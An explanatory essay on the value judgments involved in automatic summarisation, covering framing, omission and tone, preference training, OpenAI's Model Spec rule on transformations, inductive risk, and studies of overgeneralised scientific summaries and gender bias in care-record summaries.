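# Value judgments hidden in summarisation and other narrow language tasks

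## What a summary has to decide

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to turn a long text, or many texts, into a short one that keeps the important content. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time their programs could only summarise. The usual tool today is a large language model, a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text and can summarise, translate or draft a letter on request. Summarising is a standard example of a narrow task, one with a limited, stated output, and people who ask for a summary are not asking for an opinion.

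A summary drops most of its source text (the text or set of texts that it condenses), so writing one requires deciding what to keep. In *Automatic summarising*, the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (1998) defined the operation as "content reduction by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". Most of the difficulty is in judging what is important. The source text does not label its sentences by importance, and where it reports a dispute, the two sides would label them differently.

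### Copying sentences and writing new ones

*Automatic Summarization* (Nenkova and McKeown, 2011) calls a summary extractive if it consists of sentences copied from the source, and abstractive if it conveys the main information in the summariser's own words. Extraction came first. Hans Peter Luhn's 1958 program counted the words in an article, set aside those that are common everywhere (such as "the") and those that hardly occur, and picked the sentences in which the remaining words clustered most densely. Later systems learned from examples which sentences to pick, and then neural networks began to write their own. Whether these systems extracted or abstracted depended on their design. A current language model can do either, or mix the two, depending on the instruction, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Automatic Text Summarization with Exploration of LLM-Based Methods* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues,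 2024) points out.

Extraction can introduce slant even though it only copies sentences, because it has to select them and put them in some order. Luhn's rule, for example, treats what the author keeps repeating as what matters. Order matters too. Nenkova and McKeown reproduce two summaries made of the same six sentences about a ceremony in Nairobi, a year after the bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In one, the 215 people who died in Kenya appear in the last sentence, after Osama bin Laden, President Clinton and the federal prosecutors, while in the other they appear in the second sentence. Readers rated the second version better because it was more coherent, a reason unrelated to politics, but the reordering also made the deaths more prominent. Extraction keeps the original wording, so any attitude the sentences convey comes from the original author, whereas an abstractive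 summariser also chooses the words.

The number of sources matters too. When a model condenses one article, the article's author has already decided how much room each side gets, and the summary can be compared with that decision. A collection of independent texts, such as a thousand residents' letters about a planning proposal, has no such author. The summariser has to decide how much room each view gets and, as *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) notes, deal with information that conflicts. The collections are also getting bigger. According to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), some recent models accept millions of words or word-pieces in a single request, enough for entire literary works. If the summary stays a paragraph long, the model has to leave out more of what it was given.

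### Salience, omission, framing and tone

Summarising mainly involves four kinds of choice. One is salience, the prominence that a summary gives to a fact by including it at all, placing it early or giving it space. One way to observe what a model treats as important in practice is to shorten the summary and see what it keeps. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, and tracked which questions about each document a reader could still answer from the summary. For reports of clinical trials, even the ten-word summaries included the condition being treated, while the study design mostly appeared only at 100 words or more.

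Every summary leaves out some of what the source text contains, so an omission matters only when the missing fact would have changed the reader's understanding.

Framing is harder to define, and most writers start from the definition that the political scientist Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves praise or blame, or what should be done. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. A report in that frame presented a civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side as the right response. A frame need not cover all four points, and it need not contain a false statement. Entman adds that frames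 are defined by what they omit as much as by what they include, so framing overlaps with the first two choices. It is best thought of as the combined effect of salience, omission and wording when they favour the same view.

Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. They offered a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

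*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) prints two summaries of one BBC article. The human writer reported a study which found that burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. The model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi regard both as compatible with the underlying facts, but the second turns a finding into a scandal and leaves out both the study and the species. This is framing without slant, if slant means a systematic tilt towards one side of a dispute, because nobody in particular gains from calling the affair a scandal.

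The last of the four is tone, the attitude that word choice conveys, such as approval, alarm or anger. A careless summary can tone down the language of its source as well as exaggerate it. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) raises the first concern, discussing a news report that quoted at length campaign groups' condemnation of an American climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but a reader would not learn from it how angry they were. Flat wording is therefore not necessarily neutral, since it can favour the target of the anger.

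### One council vote, three summaries

An invented example illustrates the four choices. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the city council has voted 7–4 to close a homeless shelter that houses 120 people and costs $2m a year. It adds that reported crime nearby had risen 18% and that the council promises 60 replacement beds by spring. Here are three summaries of about 25 words each.

> **A.** Reported crime near a $2m-a-year shelter had risen 18%. The council has voted 7–4 to close it and promises 60 replacement beds by spring.

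> **B.** The council has voted 7–4 to close a shelter that houses 120 people. It promises 60 replacement beds by spring, enough for half of them.

> **C.** The council voted 7–4 to axe a $2m-a-year shelter, home to 120 people, and promised just 60 replacement beds by spring. Reported crime nearby had risen 18%.

All three are faithful, in the sense that they state nothing the source text does not support. (The line is easy to cross. Had B said that no beds would come until spring, it would have been false to the source, which allows for an earlier date.)

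Summary A frames the closure as a council dealing with a problem. It puts crime and cost first, so readers infer that the closure was a response to them. Neither the newspaper report nor A claims that the shelter caused the crime. A also omits the 120 residents, which makes the 60 beds sound like enough.

B reads as a story about people losing their beds. The main choice here is to omit the crime figure and the cost, which makes the council appear to have acted for no reason. B's closing phrase is simple arithmetic, but it draws more attention to the shortfall than the bare number does.

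C leaves nothing out, but its tone is hostile to the decision. Most of that hostility would go if "axed" became "voted to close", "home to" became "housing", and "just" were cut. A would still give the crime figure more prominence, because A opens with it and C puts it last, where it looks like an afterthought. A checker who went through C fact by fact would have no reason to object, because every fact is correct.

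### Choices, value-laden choices and contested values

Arguments about whether summaries are neutral tend to run three things together, and the shelter can help to separate them.

Some choices in writing a summary don't matter, such as whether to write "7–4" or "seven votes to four". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarise, treats the balance between brevity and coverage as another such choice, calling it "an arbitrary decision". That seems right about the length itself, but less obviously right about what gets left out to make a summary shorter.

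A choice is value-laden when the facts and the stated purpose leave it open, so whoever makes it has to rely on some view of what matters. Suppose the shelter summary has room for one more detail, either the margin of the vote or the date of the replacement beds. Someone interested in how the council reaches decisions would keep the margin, and someone interested in what happens next would keep the date. Neither choice is wrong, and readers wouldn't complain about either.

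A stated purpose can settle what a summary should include. If the city's finance committee asks for a summary of spending decisions, the $2m belongs in it, whatever the summariser thinks about homelessness. Sparck Jones thought purpose so decisive that she called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a light that leads travellers astray. Nenkova and McKeown reply that newspaper reporters write for a general audience every day. Even Sparck Jones thought some judgment always remains, because people write summaries for future uses that they can only partly foresee.

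Experts can disagree about what a summary should include even when the subject is far from politics. In the 2025 study of salience, 18 experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer each kind of question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the experts' rankings agreed at 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only at 0.26 for surveys of related research in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. Two of the five astrophysicists gave questions about a study's broader context the lowest possible score, while another gave them four out of five. The panels were small, and the experts rated types of question rather than writing summaries, so these figures are limited evidence. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were fairly consistent from one run to the next, but what they kept matched the experts'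 ratings only weakly. The average correlation was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.22 of a random baseline.

The third kind of choice depends on a contested value, one on which reasonable people or political camps disagree. An example is whether to lead the shelter summary with the 120 residents or the 18% rise in crime. That depends on how much the residents' need for a bed should weigh against their neighbours' safety, which is roughly what the council was arguing about. Entman cites a similar real case from the political scientists Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock. Most of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Many respondents presumably held both values, and the wording determined which one they thought of.

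The boundary between the last two kinds is not sharp, and it shifts with the circumstances. If the council had broken an earlier promise of replacement beds, the spring date would become part of the dispute, and a summary that repeated it without comment would favour the majority. The distinction still matters. Summaries are undoubtedly full of choices, and it is hard to deny that many of these are value-laden. But it does not follow that many of them depend on contested values, and anyone arguing that summarising is politically loaded has to show that separately.

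### How a model learns which summary is better

Preference training, which adjusts a model to produce the outputs people prefer, can shape much of how a modern language model summarises. Nobody writes a rule that it should lead with the residents or with the crime figure. Raters, who are paid to judge outputs, see a text with two summaries and pick the better one. Researchers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score any summary as the raters would. They then gradually adjust the first model so that its summaries score higher, and they can repeat the process by having raters judge the improved summaries. The reward model is trained on the picks but not on the reasons for them, so a rater who prefers B to A because it reads more smoothly contributes the same data as one who prefers it because the residents deserve to come first.

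This raises two questions. The first is how neutral these narrow tasks are: how often a summariser faces a choice that depends on a contested value, and whether any standard could settle such choices without taking a side. The second is whether training on these tasks teaches contested values. Stiennon and colleagues trained on posts from the internet forum Reddit, including one in which a young man asked for tips about a first date at the beach. A model that learns from comparisons between summaries of such posts may learn only to write clearly and cover the source well. Or it may learn a habit, such as putting the most sympathetic person first, that makes no difference when it summarises that post but matters a good deal when it summarises the material about the shelter.

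## The view that summarising has a fairly clear standard

Since the field began, some people have held that the source text and the reader's purpose determine nearly all the choices that matter in a summary, leaving little for anyone's values to decide. They can think summarising is close to neutral and still accept that a summariser makes choices.

### Luhn's cure for the human abstracter

In *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), Luhn of IBM complained that an abstract depends on its writer's "background, attitude, and disposition". He proposed replacing the writer with an IBM 704 computer, which would scan the full text of a technical paper or magazine article, score its sentences using only word statistics, and print the highest-scoring ones as an "auto-abstract".

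The best sentences are those in which the article's frequent words cluster. *The Identification of Important Concepts in Highly Structured Technical Papers* (Paice and Jones, 1993) explains how a program scores them. The program counts words by their stems, so "vote" and "voted" count together, and treats the most frequent ones as significant. It scores each cluster by how many significant and non-significant words it contains, gives each sentence the score of its best cluster, and prints every sentence that scores above a set threshold.

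The method relies on Luhn's observation that authors tend to mention important concepts many times. It delivers some of what he wanted, because the program will print the same sentences on every run, whoever operates it, while two human abstracters may summarise the same article differently.

But a consistent procedure can still favour the same side every time. This one counts words rather than ideas, so an author's vocabulary can determine what it treats as important. Suppose a longer article about the shelter mentions crime nine times, always as "crime", and the people who sleep there nine times, as "residents", "guests", "the homeless" and "those inside". The program may well treat "crime" as significant but none of the words for the people, so it prints the sentences about crime. Nobody's attitude or disposition towards the subject is involved, and the reporter may just have disliked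 repeating a noun.

This hardly matters for a technical paper. An abstract is supposed to represent the author's paper, so it makes sense to defer to the author's emphasis, and there is no opposing side that might lose space. Later researchers doubted the method for a different reason. Paice and Jones report that H. P. Edmundson's 1969 work suggested that clusters of frequent words were a rather poor clue to which sentences matter. Researchers turned to other clues, such as a sentence's position, or cue words that counted for it ("important", "definitely") or against it ("perhaps", "unclear"). Using cue words this way is sensible for finding a paper's main claim, but in a report of a dispute it would favour whichever side expressed fewer doubts.

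Paice and Jones thought extraction methods suited technical exposition and were "unlikely to work well on (say) political news reports". So the early case for a mechanical standard was mostly about scientific papers, and extending it to newspapers and council minutes is a further step.

### What OpenAI's researchers called straightforward

The best-known modern statement of the view is one sentence near the end of OpenAI's 2020 paper on training models to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues write that "deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward", and they contrast summarising with tasks that have more complex objectives, where people might disagree about how the model should behave.

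In the same discussion, the researchers concede that for the harder tasks it would probably be wrong to treat their own judgments as the gold standard. They say developers should include people from the groups that the technology affects, both in defining good behaviour and as paid raters. This implies that summarising did not need such input, and the researchers did set their own standard for it, aiming for summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

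The other concession is about the source texts. Reddit users wrote the posts with little moderation, and many are offensive or reflect harmful social biases. The trained models can therefore produce biased or offensive summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues recommend studying the potential harms before deploying such models to users. This concession concerns only bias that comes from the posts. A model that faithfully condenses a sexist post will produce a sexist summary, even if the standard for a good summary is clear. The concession does not cover slant that the summariser adds to a fair source text.

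Elsewhere in the paper, Stiennon and colleagues call summarising "a subjective task", but this probably doesn't contradict the view that it has a fairly clear standard. They mean that no formula measures the quality of a summary well. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, matched human judgments poorly, so they needed people to do the judging. People can agree about things they cannot reduce to a formula, such as whether a joke is funny or a sentence sounds natural. The researchers also had a working test, which was how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

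They do not argue for the remark at any length, and "fairly" leaves some room. But one can build a decent case for it.

### The case for a clear standard

The source text limits what a summary can contain. A model asked whether the city should close the shelter has to find its own facts, weigh them and perhaps reach a verdict, and values can enter at every stage. If it is asked instead to summarise the newspaper's report, it shouldn't add research on shelters and crime or recommend anything. The three shelter summaries differ in slant, but a reader of any of them would learn that the council voted 7–4 to close the shelter and promised 60 replacement beds by spring. Opinions about homelessness that aren't tied to a source need not have any facts in common. The limit is looser when the source is a thousand letters rather than one report.

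Anyone who has the source text can also check the summary against it. Stiennon and colleagues make this point by comparing summarising with driving. An inaccurate summary of a news article does little damage, and to notice it "one simply has to read the original article", whereas a car that imitates human drivers may be unsafe in ways that are more serious and harder to spot. Readers can detect some errors from the source's title alone. The program that Paice and Jones built summarised a paper on how grazing by Brent geese affects winter wheat, and its summary described a study of the effect of geese "on the each field a grid of winter wheat".

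This argument is weaker than it looks, because Stiennon and colleagues define a good summary for a reader who cannot read the original, and so cannot check the summary against it. An editor or a developer can check a sample on the reader's behalf and will catch false statements. Omissions are harder to catch, because the checker has to judge which facts were important, and critics of the clear-standard view emphasise this difficulty.

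On this view, the reader's purpose sets the standard for a summary. Paice and Jones show how well this can work when the purpose is narrow. They limited their program to research papers on growing crops and listed in advance what an abstract might need to mention, such as the crop species, the variety, any pest, the place, the years and the soil. The program then searched for stock phrases, such as "effect of" one thing "on" another, and used the words around them to fill each slot. Where a paper did not make clear which property of the crop it was about, the program defaulted to yield. That default technically ranks quantity above taste or hardiness, though it is hard to imagine a reader of crop research objecting.

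So a field with a shared purpose can have something close to a checklist for its summaries. Consistent with this, experts in the 2025 study of salience agreed more about what to keep from clinical trial reports, which have fairly standard contents, than from astrophysics discussion sections, which don't. Even in crop research, though, the checklist worked better for a paper's topic than for its findings. Paice and Jones thought findings were harder to identify and left the full analysis of them for later. In the meantime, the program copied whole sentences that contained phrases such as "results indicate that".

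A defender of this view can say that much of the remaining disagreement is noise. Judges get tired, misread a post, or face two summaries that are about equally good. Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers on their project, who had set the standard themselves, agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Even this low rate could be compatible with a clear standard. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, that each judge spots it with probability p, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. A majority vote among five such judges would pick the better summary about 97% of the time. On these assumptions, the standard is clear and individual judges are somewhat unreliable at applying it.

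The same agreement rate could also arise if judges never made mistakes but had different tastes. Suppose 84% of judges always favour one kind of summary and 16% always favour another. Two judges picked at random will again agree 73% of the time, because the formula is the same. The majority vote then reflects only the taste of the larger group, and adding judges makes the result more certain but no more correct. Since the agreement rate is the same in both cases, it would help to know whether the same people keep ending up on the same side, and whether the sides are related to their politics or backgrounds, because disagreement that follows those patterns isn't noise.

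### Transformations in OpenAI's rules

Something like the clear-standard view still appears in the rules companies set for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, has a rule about requests to "transform" text that the user has supplied. The tasks it lists include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. The model should comply with limited requests of this kind even when the text is restricted or sensitive material that it would not ordinarily produce, provided the output contains only material from the user's input. The model must not add new disallowed content, infer missing parts, or refine dangerous details.

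OpenAI's stated reason is that rewording text the user already has adds little risk of harm, and that other tools can do many of these jobs anyway. This is not a claim that summaries are neutral, or that a summary is not the model's own speech. But the rule does seem to rely on a similar idea, that the user provides the content and the model changes only its form.

That picture fits some of the listed tasks better than others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table with just each person's name, class year and phone number. The user has already chosen what to include, so the model has nothing to rank. Translation leaves more open because the translator chooses the words, but it normally keeps all the content in the same order. When a user asks for a summary of a report on the shelter, the model has to choose what to include. All three shelter summaries,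 despite their slant, would satisfy a rule against adding material.

The rule is probably still in force. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes to the guidance on teenage users and false premises, among other things, and some unspecified small edits, but mention no change to the treatment of transformations. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

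Other parts of the document show that OpenAI knows selection can mislead. OpenAI forbids a model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", and gives "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one way of steering. It is unclear whether this covers unintended slant, since a model that opens with the crime figure out of habit is hardly pursuing an agenda. A separate default, that the model should fairly describe the significant views on a topic, is more relevant. But OpenAI illustrates it with questions that users ask the model, about taxes on the wealthy or whether to adopt a dog, rather than with texts they want summarised.

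### When the purpose leaves the ranking open

A summariser who knows what a summary is for can tell which facts are relevant, but often not how to rank them. Suppose a council member asks for a summary of the shelter report in order to decide whether to support reversing the closure. This purpose is very definite, and the 120 residents, the rise in crime and the $2m all bear on the decision. But which fact should come first, and which can be cut if space is short, depends on how much each should count, and the council member is still trying to work that out. Crop scientists could leave such a choice to a default because none of them minded it, whereas half the town would mind a default here.

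The natural reply is that the model can ask the council member, who is the right person to say what matters to them, and then it no longer has to guess. OpenAI's guidance partly supports this. Under it, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question, and in most cases it should attempt the task and mention what further information would help. If asked for popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for the city in New York and invite a correction if the user meant another one. A summary could similarly note that it leads with the vote and the beds and that a fuller account of the crime figures is available, so the user would at least know that the model had made a choice.

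This seems to me a good reply when there is one user with time to answer. But a user who has not read the report can only choose among the considerations the model mentions, and the question "residents or crime?" already leaves out the cost. There also isn't always someone to ask. A summary at the top of a news page has thousands of readers who would answer differently, and most of them will never see the question. The publisher can answer for them, but then the publisher decides whether the residents or the crime figure comes first.

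## The view that every summary applies values

If someone always has to decide whether the residents or the crime figure comes first, then no summary may be neutral. Some recent work takes this position outright. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of language models that condense financial material, states that summarising "is not neutral compression but a process of selecting and aggregating perspectives", an idea it credits to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues. It adds that selective omission is itself a form of bias. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) lists 30 tasks, such as picking a flight or dividing a maths class into groups, and names a value for each that people and models may apply without mentioning it. Two of the tasks are to write a summary within a word limit. For one of these, a summary of a news article about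 a virtual-reality headset, the value is privacy, presumably because the summariser has to decide whether to use some of the words on it.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *When AI Helps Write Research, What Happens to Lived Experience* (2026), a guest post about disability, goes further. It warns that AI tools soften what disabled people say, especially when their testimony challenges institutions. Its concern is that the tools "may make structural injustice easier to absorb", and it explicitly sets misrepresentation aside.

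These claims differ in strength. Almost anyone can agree that a word limit forces a decision about privacy, but agreeing with the guest post also requires a view about what is unjust. How much the general claim shows depends on the argument for it, which people seldom write out in full.

### The argument from omission

Most versions come down to something like this:

1. A summary leaves out some of its source text.
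2. Leaving things out requires a ranking of what is important.
3. Importance is relative to a reader and a purpose.
4. Where the reader and the purpose do not settle the ranking, some value settles it.

Summaries leave things out. A summariser can also shorten a text by generalising, such as by replacing "apples and pears" with "fruit", but that loses detail too.

A program that kept every tenth sentence would leave out most of a text without ranking anything, but it would not be producing summaries in Sparck Jones's sense, since she required them to keep what is important. A summary can also reflect a ranking that nobody is aware of. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, what the models kept as their summaries got shorter suggested a consistent ranking, but asking them directly to rate what was important did not reveal it. People who want to object to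 such a ranking must first reconstruct it from the summaries. *Loss by Omission* (2026), a Digital Orientalist essay on summarising tools and historical knowledge, similarly complains that a model's training data and their biases shape its output, and that it is extremely hard for people to work out how the model produced it.

Even people who think summarising has a clear standard rely on the idea that importance depends on the reader and the purpose. Sparck Jones distinguished two ways for a program to find what matters. It can look for signs of importance in the source text, as Luhn's did, or search for kinds of fact that its designer chose in advance, as the crop-research program did. She compared the second method to viewing the source "through glasses of a particular aperture or colour". The first method adopts the author's priorities, which may not be the reader's, although it seems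 more neutral.

Sparck Jones also separated "tied" situations, where the summariser knows who will use the summary, when and what for, from "floating" ones, where nobody has specified this precisely. A marketing department that wants product descriptions for one sales drive is in a tied situation. A news site that puts a summary above every article is in a floating one, where the purpose settles much less about what to include. Even a specific request can leave a lot open. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) gave models transcripts of people narrating their lives, and asked for summaries that focused on how each person found meaning and had a section on the person's core values. The request did not determine which episodes best reveal someone's values.

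The last step of the argument is the weakest, because something must settle the ranking but it need not be a value. A coin toss could settle it, or the accident that a reporter repeated the word "crime" but varied the words for the residents. Whoever adopts a procedure has judged its results good enough, which involves some view of what matters, but that view explains little about the ranking when a publisher chose the summariser for its price and never thought about shelters. It seems more accurate to say that when a summary's purpose doesn't settle the ranking, either a judgment or an accident does. Readers see the crime figure first in both cases and can't tell which was responsible.

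With that amendment the argument works, and it probably covers every summary of any length. It proves that summaries contain value-laden choices, such as whether to include the margin of the council's vote or the date of the replacement beds. To show that the values are contested, it needs the further premise that the sides in a dispute disagree about the choices left open. That is true of the shelter report but not of most papers on winter wheat, so researchers have to check each text, as audits of news summaries such as Pastorino and Moosavi's begin to do.

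### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about whether scientists make value judgments. Some argued that they do, because a scientist has to choose one problem to study over another. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), agreed with their conclusion but found such arguments "utterly too frail". Opponents could reply that choosing a problem happens before the science starts and is no part of its method. That reply fails for summarising, because choosing what to include is most of the task. The argument Rudner offered instead also applies to summaries, and it is especially useful for thinking about caveats.

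He starts from the fact that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and this became the usual name for the argument.

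*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument from inductive risk beyond the final verdict to earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods, characterise data and interpret them. Its examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer. Some animals get cancer even without exposure, so researchers need a threshold for how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once; that takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

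Douglas gives values only an "indirect" role here, in deciding how much evidence to demand. Wanting dioxins to be harmless is no evidence that they are. Someone who applies her argument to summaries is claiming that the consequences of misleading a reader should affect how careful the summariser is, and need not defend leaving out a fact because it is unwelcome.

The conclusion of a diabetes trial was that dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body-mass index. Suppose a summariser is deciding whether to keep the caveat "over 26 weeks". Let p be the chance that a reader who doesn't see those words will wrongly rely on the drug for longer, H the harm if that happens, and c the burden of the extra words, which take up space and attention. The words are worth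 keeping when p × H is greater than c, so p has to exceed 1% if H is 100 times c, and 25% if H is only four times c.

The trial report may help the summariser estimate p, but it can't supply the ratio of c to H, which depends on who is reading and how much their mistakes matter. A doctor about to prescribe needs the 26-week caveat more than a student skimming abstracts for an essay. Dropping the caveat is therefore a value-laden choice, though hardly a contested one, because nobody thinks saving three words is worth harming a patient.

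Inductive risk does involve contested values when the two mistakes would harm different people. Take a dioxin study that found slightly more cancer in the dosed animals, but not enough to pass the threshold. A summary that mentions the extra cancers and omits the threshold may alarm people and cost manufacturers money. A summary that mentions only that the result fell short of the threshold may reassure people who are at risk. Manufacturers and the people living near their factories would weigh those mistakes differently, and the summariser can't work out from the study whose weighting to use.

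The usual objection, which Douglas attributes to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, is that scientists should leave the weighing of consequences to the people who apply the science. A summariser could similarly pass on the caveats and let the reader decide. Rudner anticipated part of this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was strong enough. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but strengthens it to defend his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

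Douglas's own answer applies better to summaries. Scientists take risks when they choose a method or accept a piece of data, and people who use the results can't weigh those risks if they never hear about them. Similarly, readers of a summary can't weigh the caveats it leaves out. Unlike a long summary, a two-sentence one can't include most of the caveats and leave the decision to the reader.

Rudner thought objectivity was still possible. He proposed that it consists at least partly in being precise about which value judgments an inquiry has involved. A summariser could do the equivalent by telling readers what kind of caveat it has left out, which would take fewer words than including the caveats.

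### Bolder conclusions than the scientists drew

The dulaglutide example comes from the largest study of how models treat such caveats, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether each summary stated its results more broadly than the original did. A summary counted as broader if it dropped the limits on whom a result covers ("participants in the trial" becomes "patients"), changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

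Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Most models produced many more, and asking them to avoid inaccuracies usually made things worse:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
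| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the abstracts, summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to state broad conclusions. None of the six was a Claude model, although the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 40% of the medical abstracts, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether to count that near miss as a fault is a small case of Rudner's problem. The expert summaries of the 100 full articles, published by the journal service *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion, meaning the chance that one appears divided by the chance that it does not, were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models that people use now.

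Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critical essay on the study, points out that Peters and Chin-Yee counted any wording broader than the abstract's as a fault, even a change of tense, and that an abstract is already one of the most compressed parts of a paper. A summary could therefore go beyond the abstract and still match what the whole paper supports. The test on full articles partly answers this objection, since models that had the whole text still broadened its conclusions. But the complaint about tense still holds. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would call that an error. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes warranted, but they took faithfulness to the original as their standard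 and did not judge whether the broader statements in these summaries were warranted.

So the study covers both factual errors and value-laden choices, often in the same sentence. LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. This is an error because the trial's conclusion made no general claim that the drug was safe. The model also left out the 26-week time frame. That in effect treats half a year of evidence as enough for a statement with no time limit, which is the kind of decision Rudner described. The coffee sentence involves a similar decision and hardly any error. None of this has much to do with contested values, since the choice of tense is not a political issue.

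### One care record, two genders

The other study found a fault that is much harder to call an error. Care workers in Britain and America have started using language models to condense long case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries depend on the person's gender. He took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from the records of a London local authority, and used a model to make a second version of each in which only the gender differed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He excluded records that would not be comparable after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, which left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

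Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any of his measures. Google's Gemma, also released in 2024, showed many. Its summaries used words for physical health problems about 5% more often for men, and words for mental health about 8% more often, although the men's and women's records used these words equally often. Its summaries also described men's needs or medical histories as "complex" more often (167 times for men and 105 for women), and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. It tended to open women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and men's by describing their needs.

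Individual pairs of summaries can differ strikingly. In one, a man went into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the same record about a woman mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations".

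Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the pattern, and the overall gaps of 5% and 8% are much smaller. Those gaps come from counts that pool six summaries of each record, which somewhat overstates the amount of evidence. The records were short, and both 2024 models were small. The study also did not test whether care workers would act differently, though Rickman thinks it likely that a summary stressing someone's needs could get them help sooner.

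Rickman checked for invented illnesses by searching the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that were missing from the source, and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities across all four models. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from what it left out or softened when the person was a woman. Each summary in a pair can be faithful to its source, so the fault is mostly a value-laden choice rather than a factual error.

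Someone who thinks summarising has a clear standard might say that Gemma didn't make a choice but simply did the job badly, because councils allocate care according to need and the summary should therefore mention the chest infection. That is fair for the worst pairs, but less convincing for the woman who is independent despite her limitations. A social worker might stress her abilities out of respect for her, or her limitations to get her more help, and the purpose of the record allows both. But almost nobody would defend choosing between them based on her gender. The fault therefore goes against a widely shared value, equal treatment for equal need, and finding it does not require taking a political side.

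*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary that discusses Rickman's study, infers from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that the bias came from one model's training choices and was avoidable. (The commentary also claims that Gemma recast women's problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. In Rickman's results, the model that used "emotional" more for women was BART, an older model, and it used "anxious" almost entirely for men.) The inference seems right, and it suggests that some slants can be avoided even if every summary involves values. But passing a gender-swap test does not make a summariser neutral in general, since a model that played down everyone's illnesses equally would also pass.

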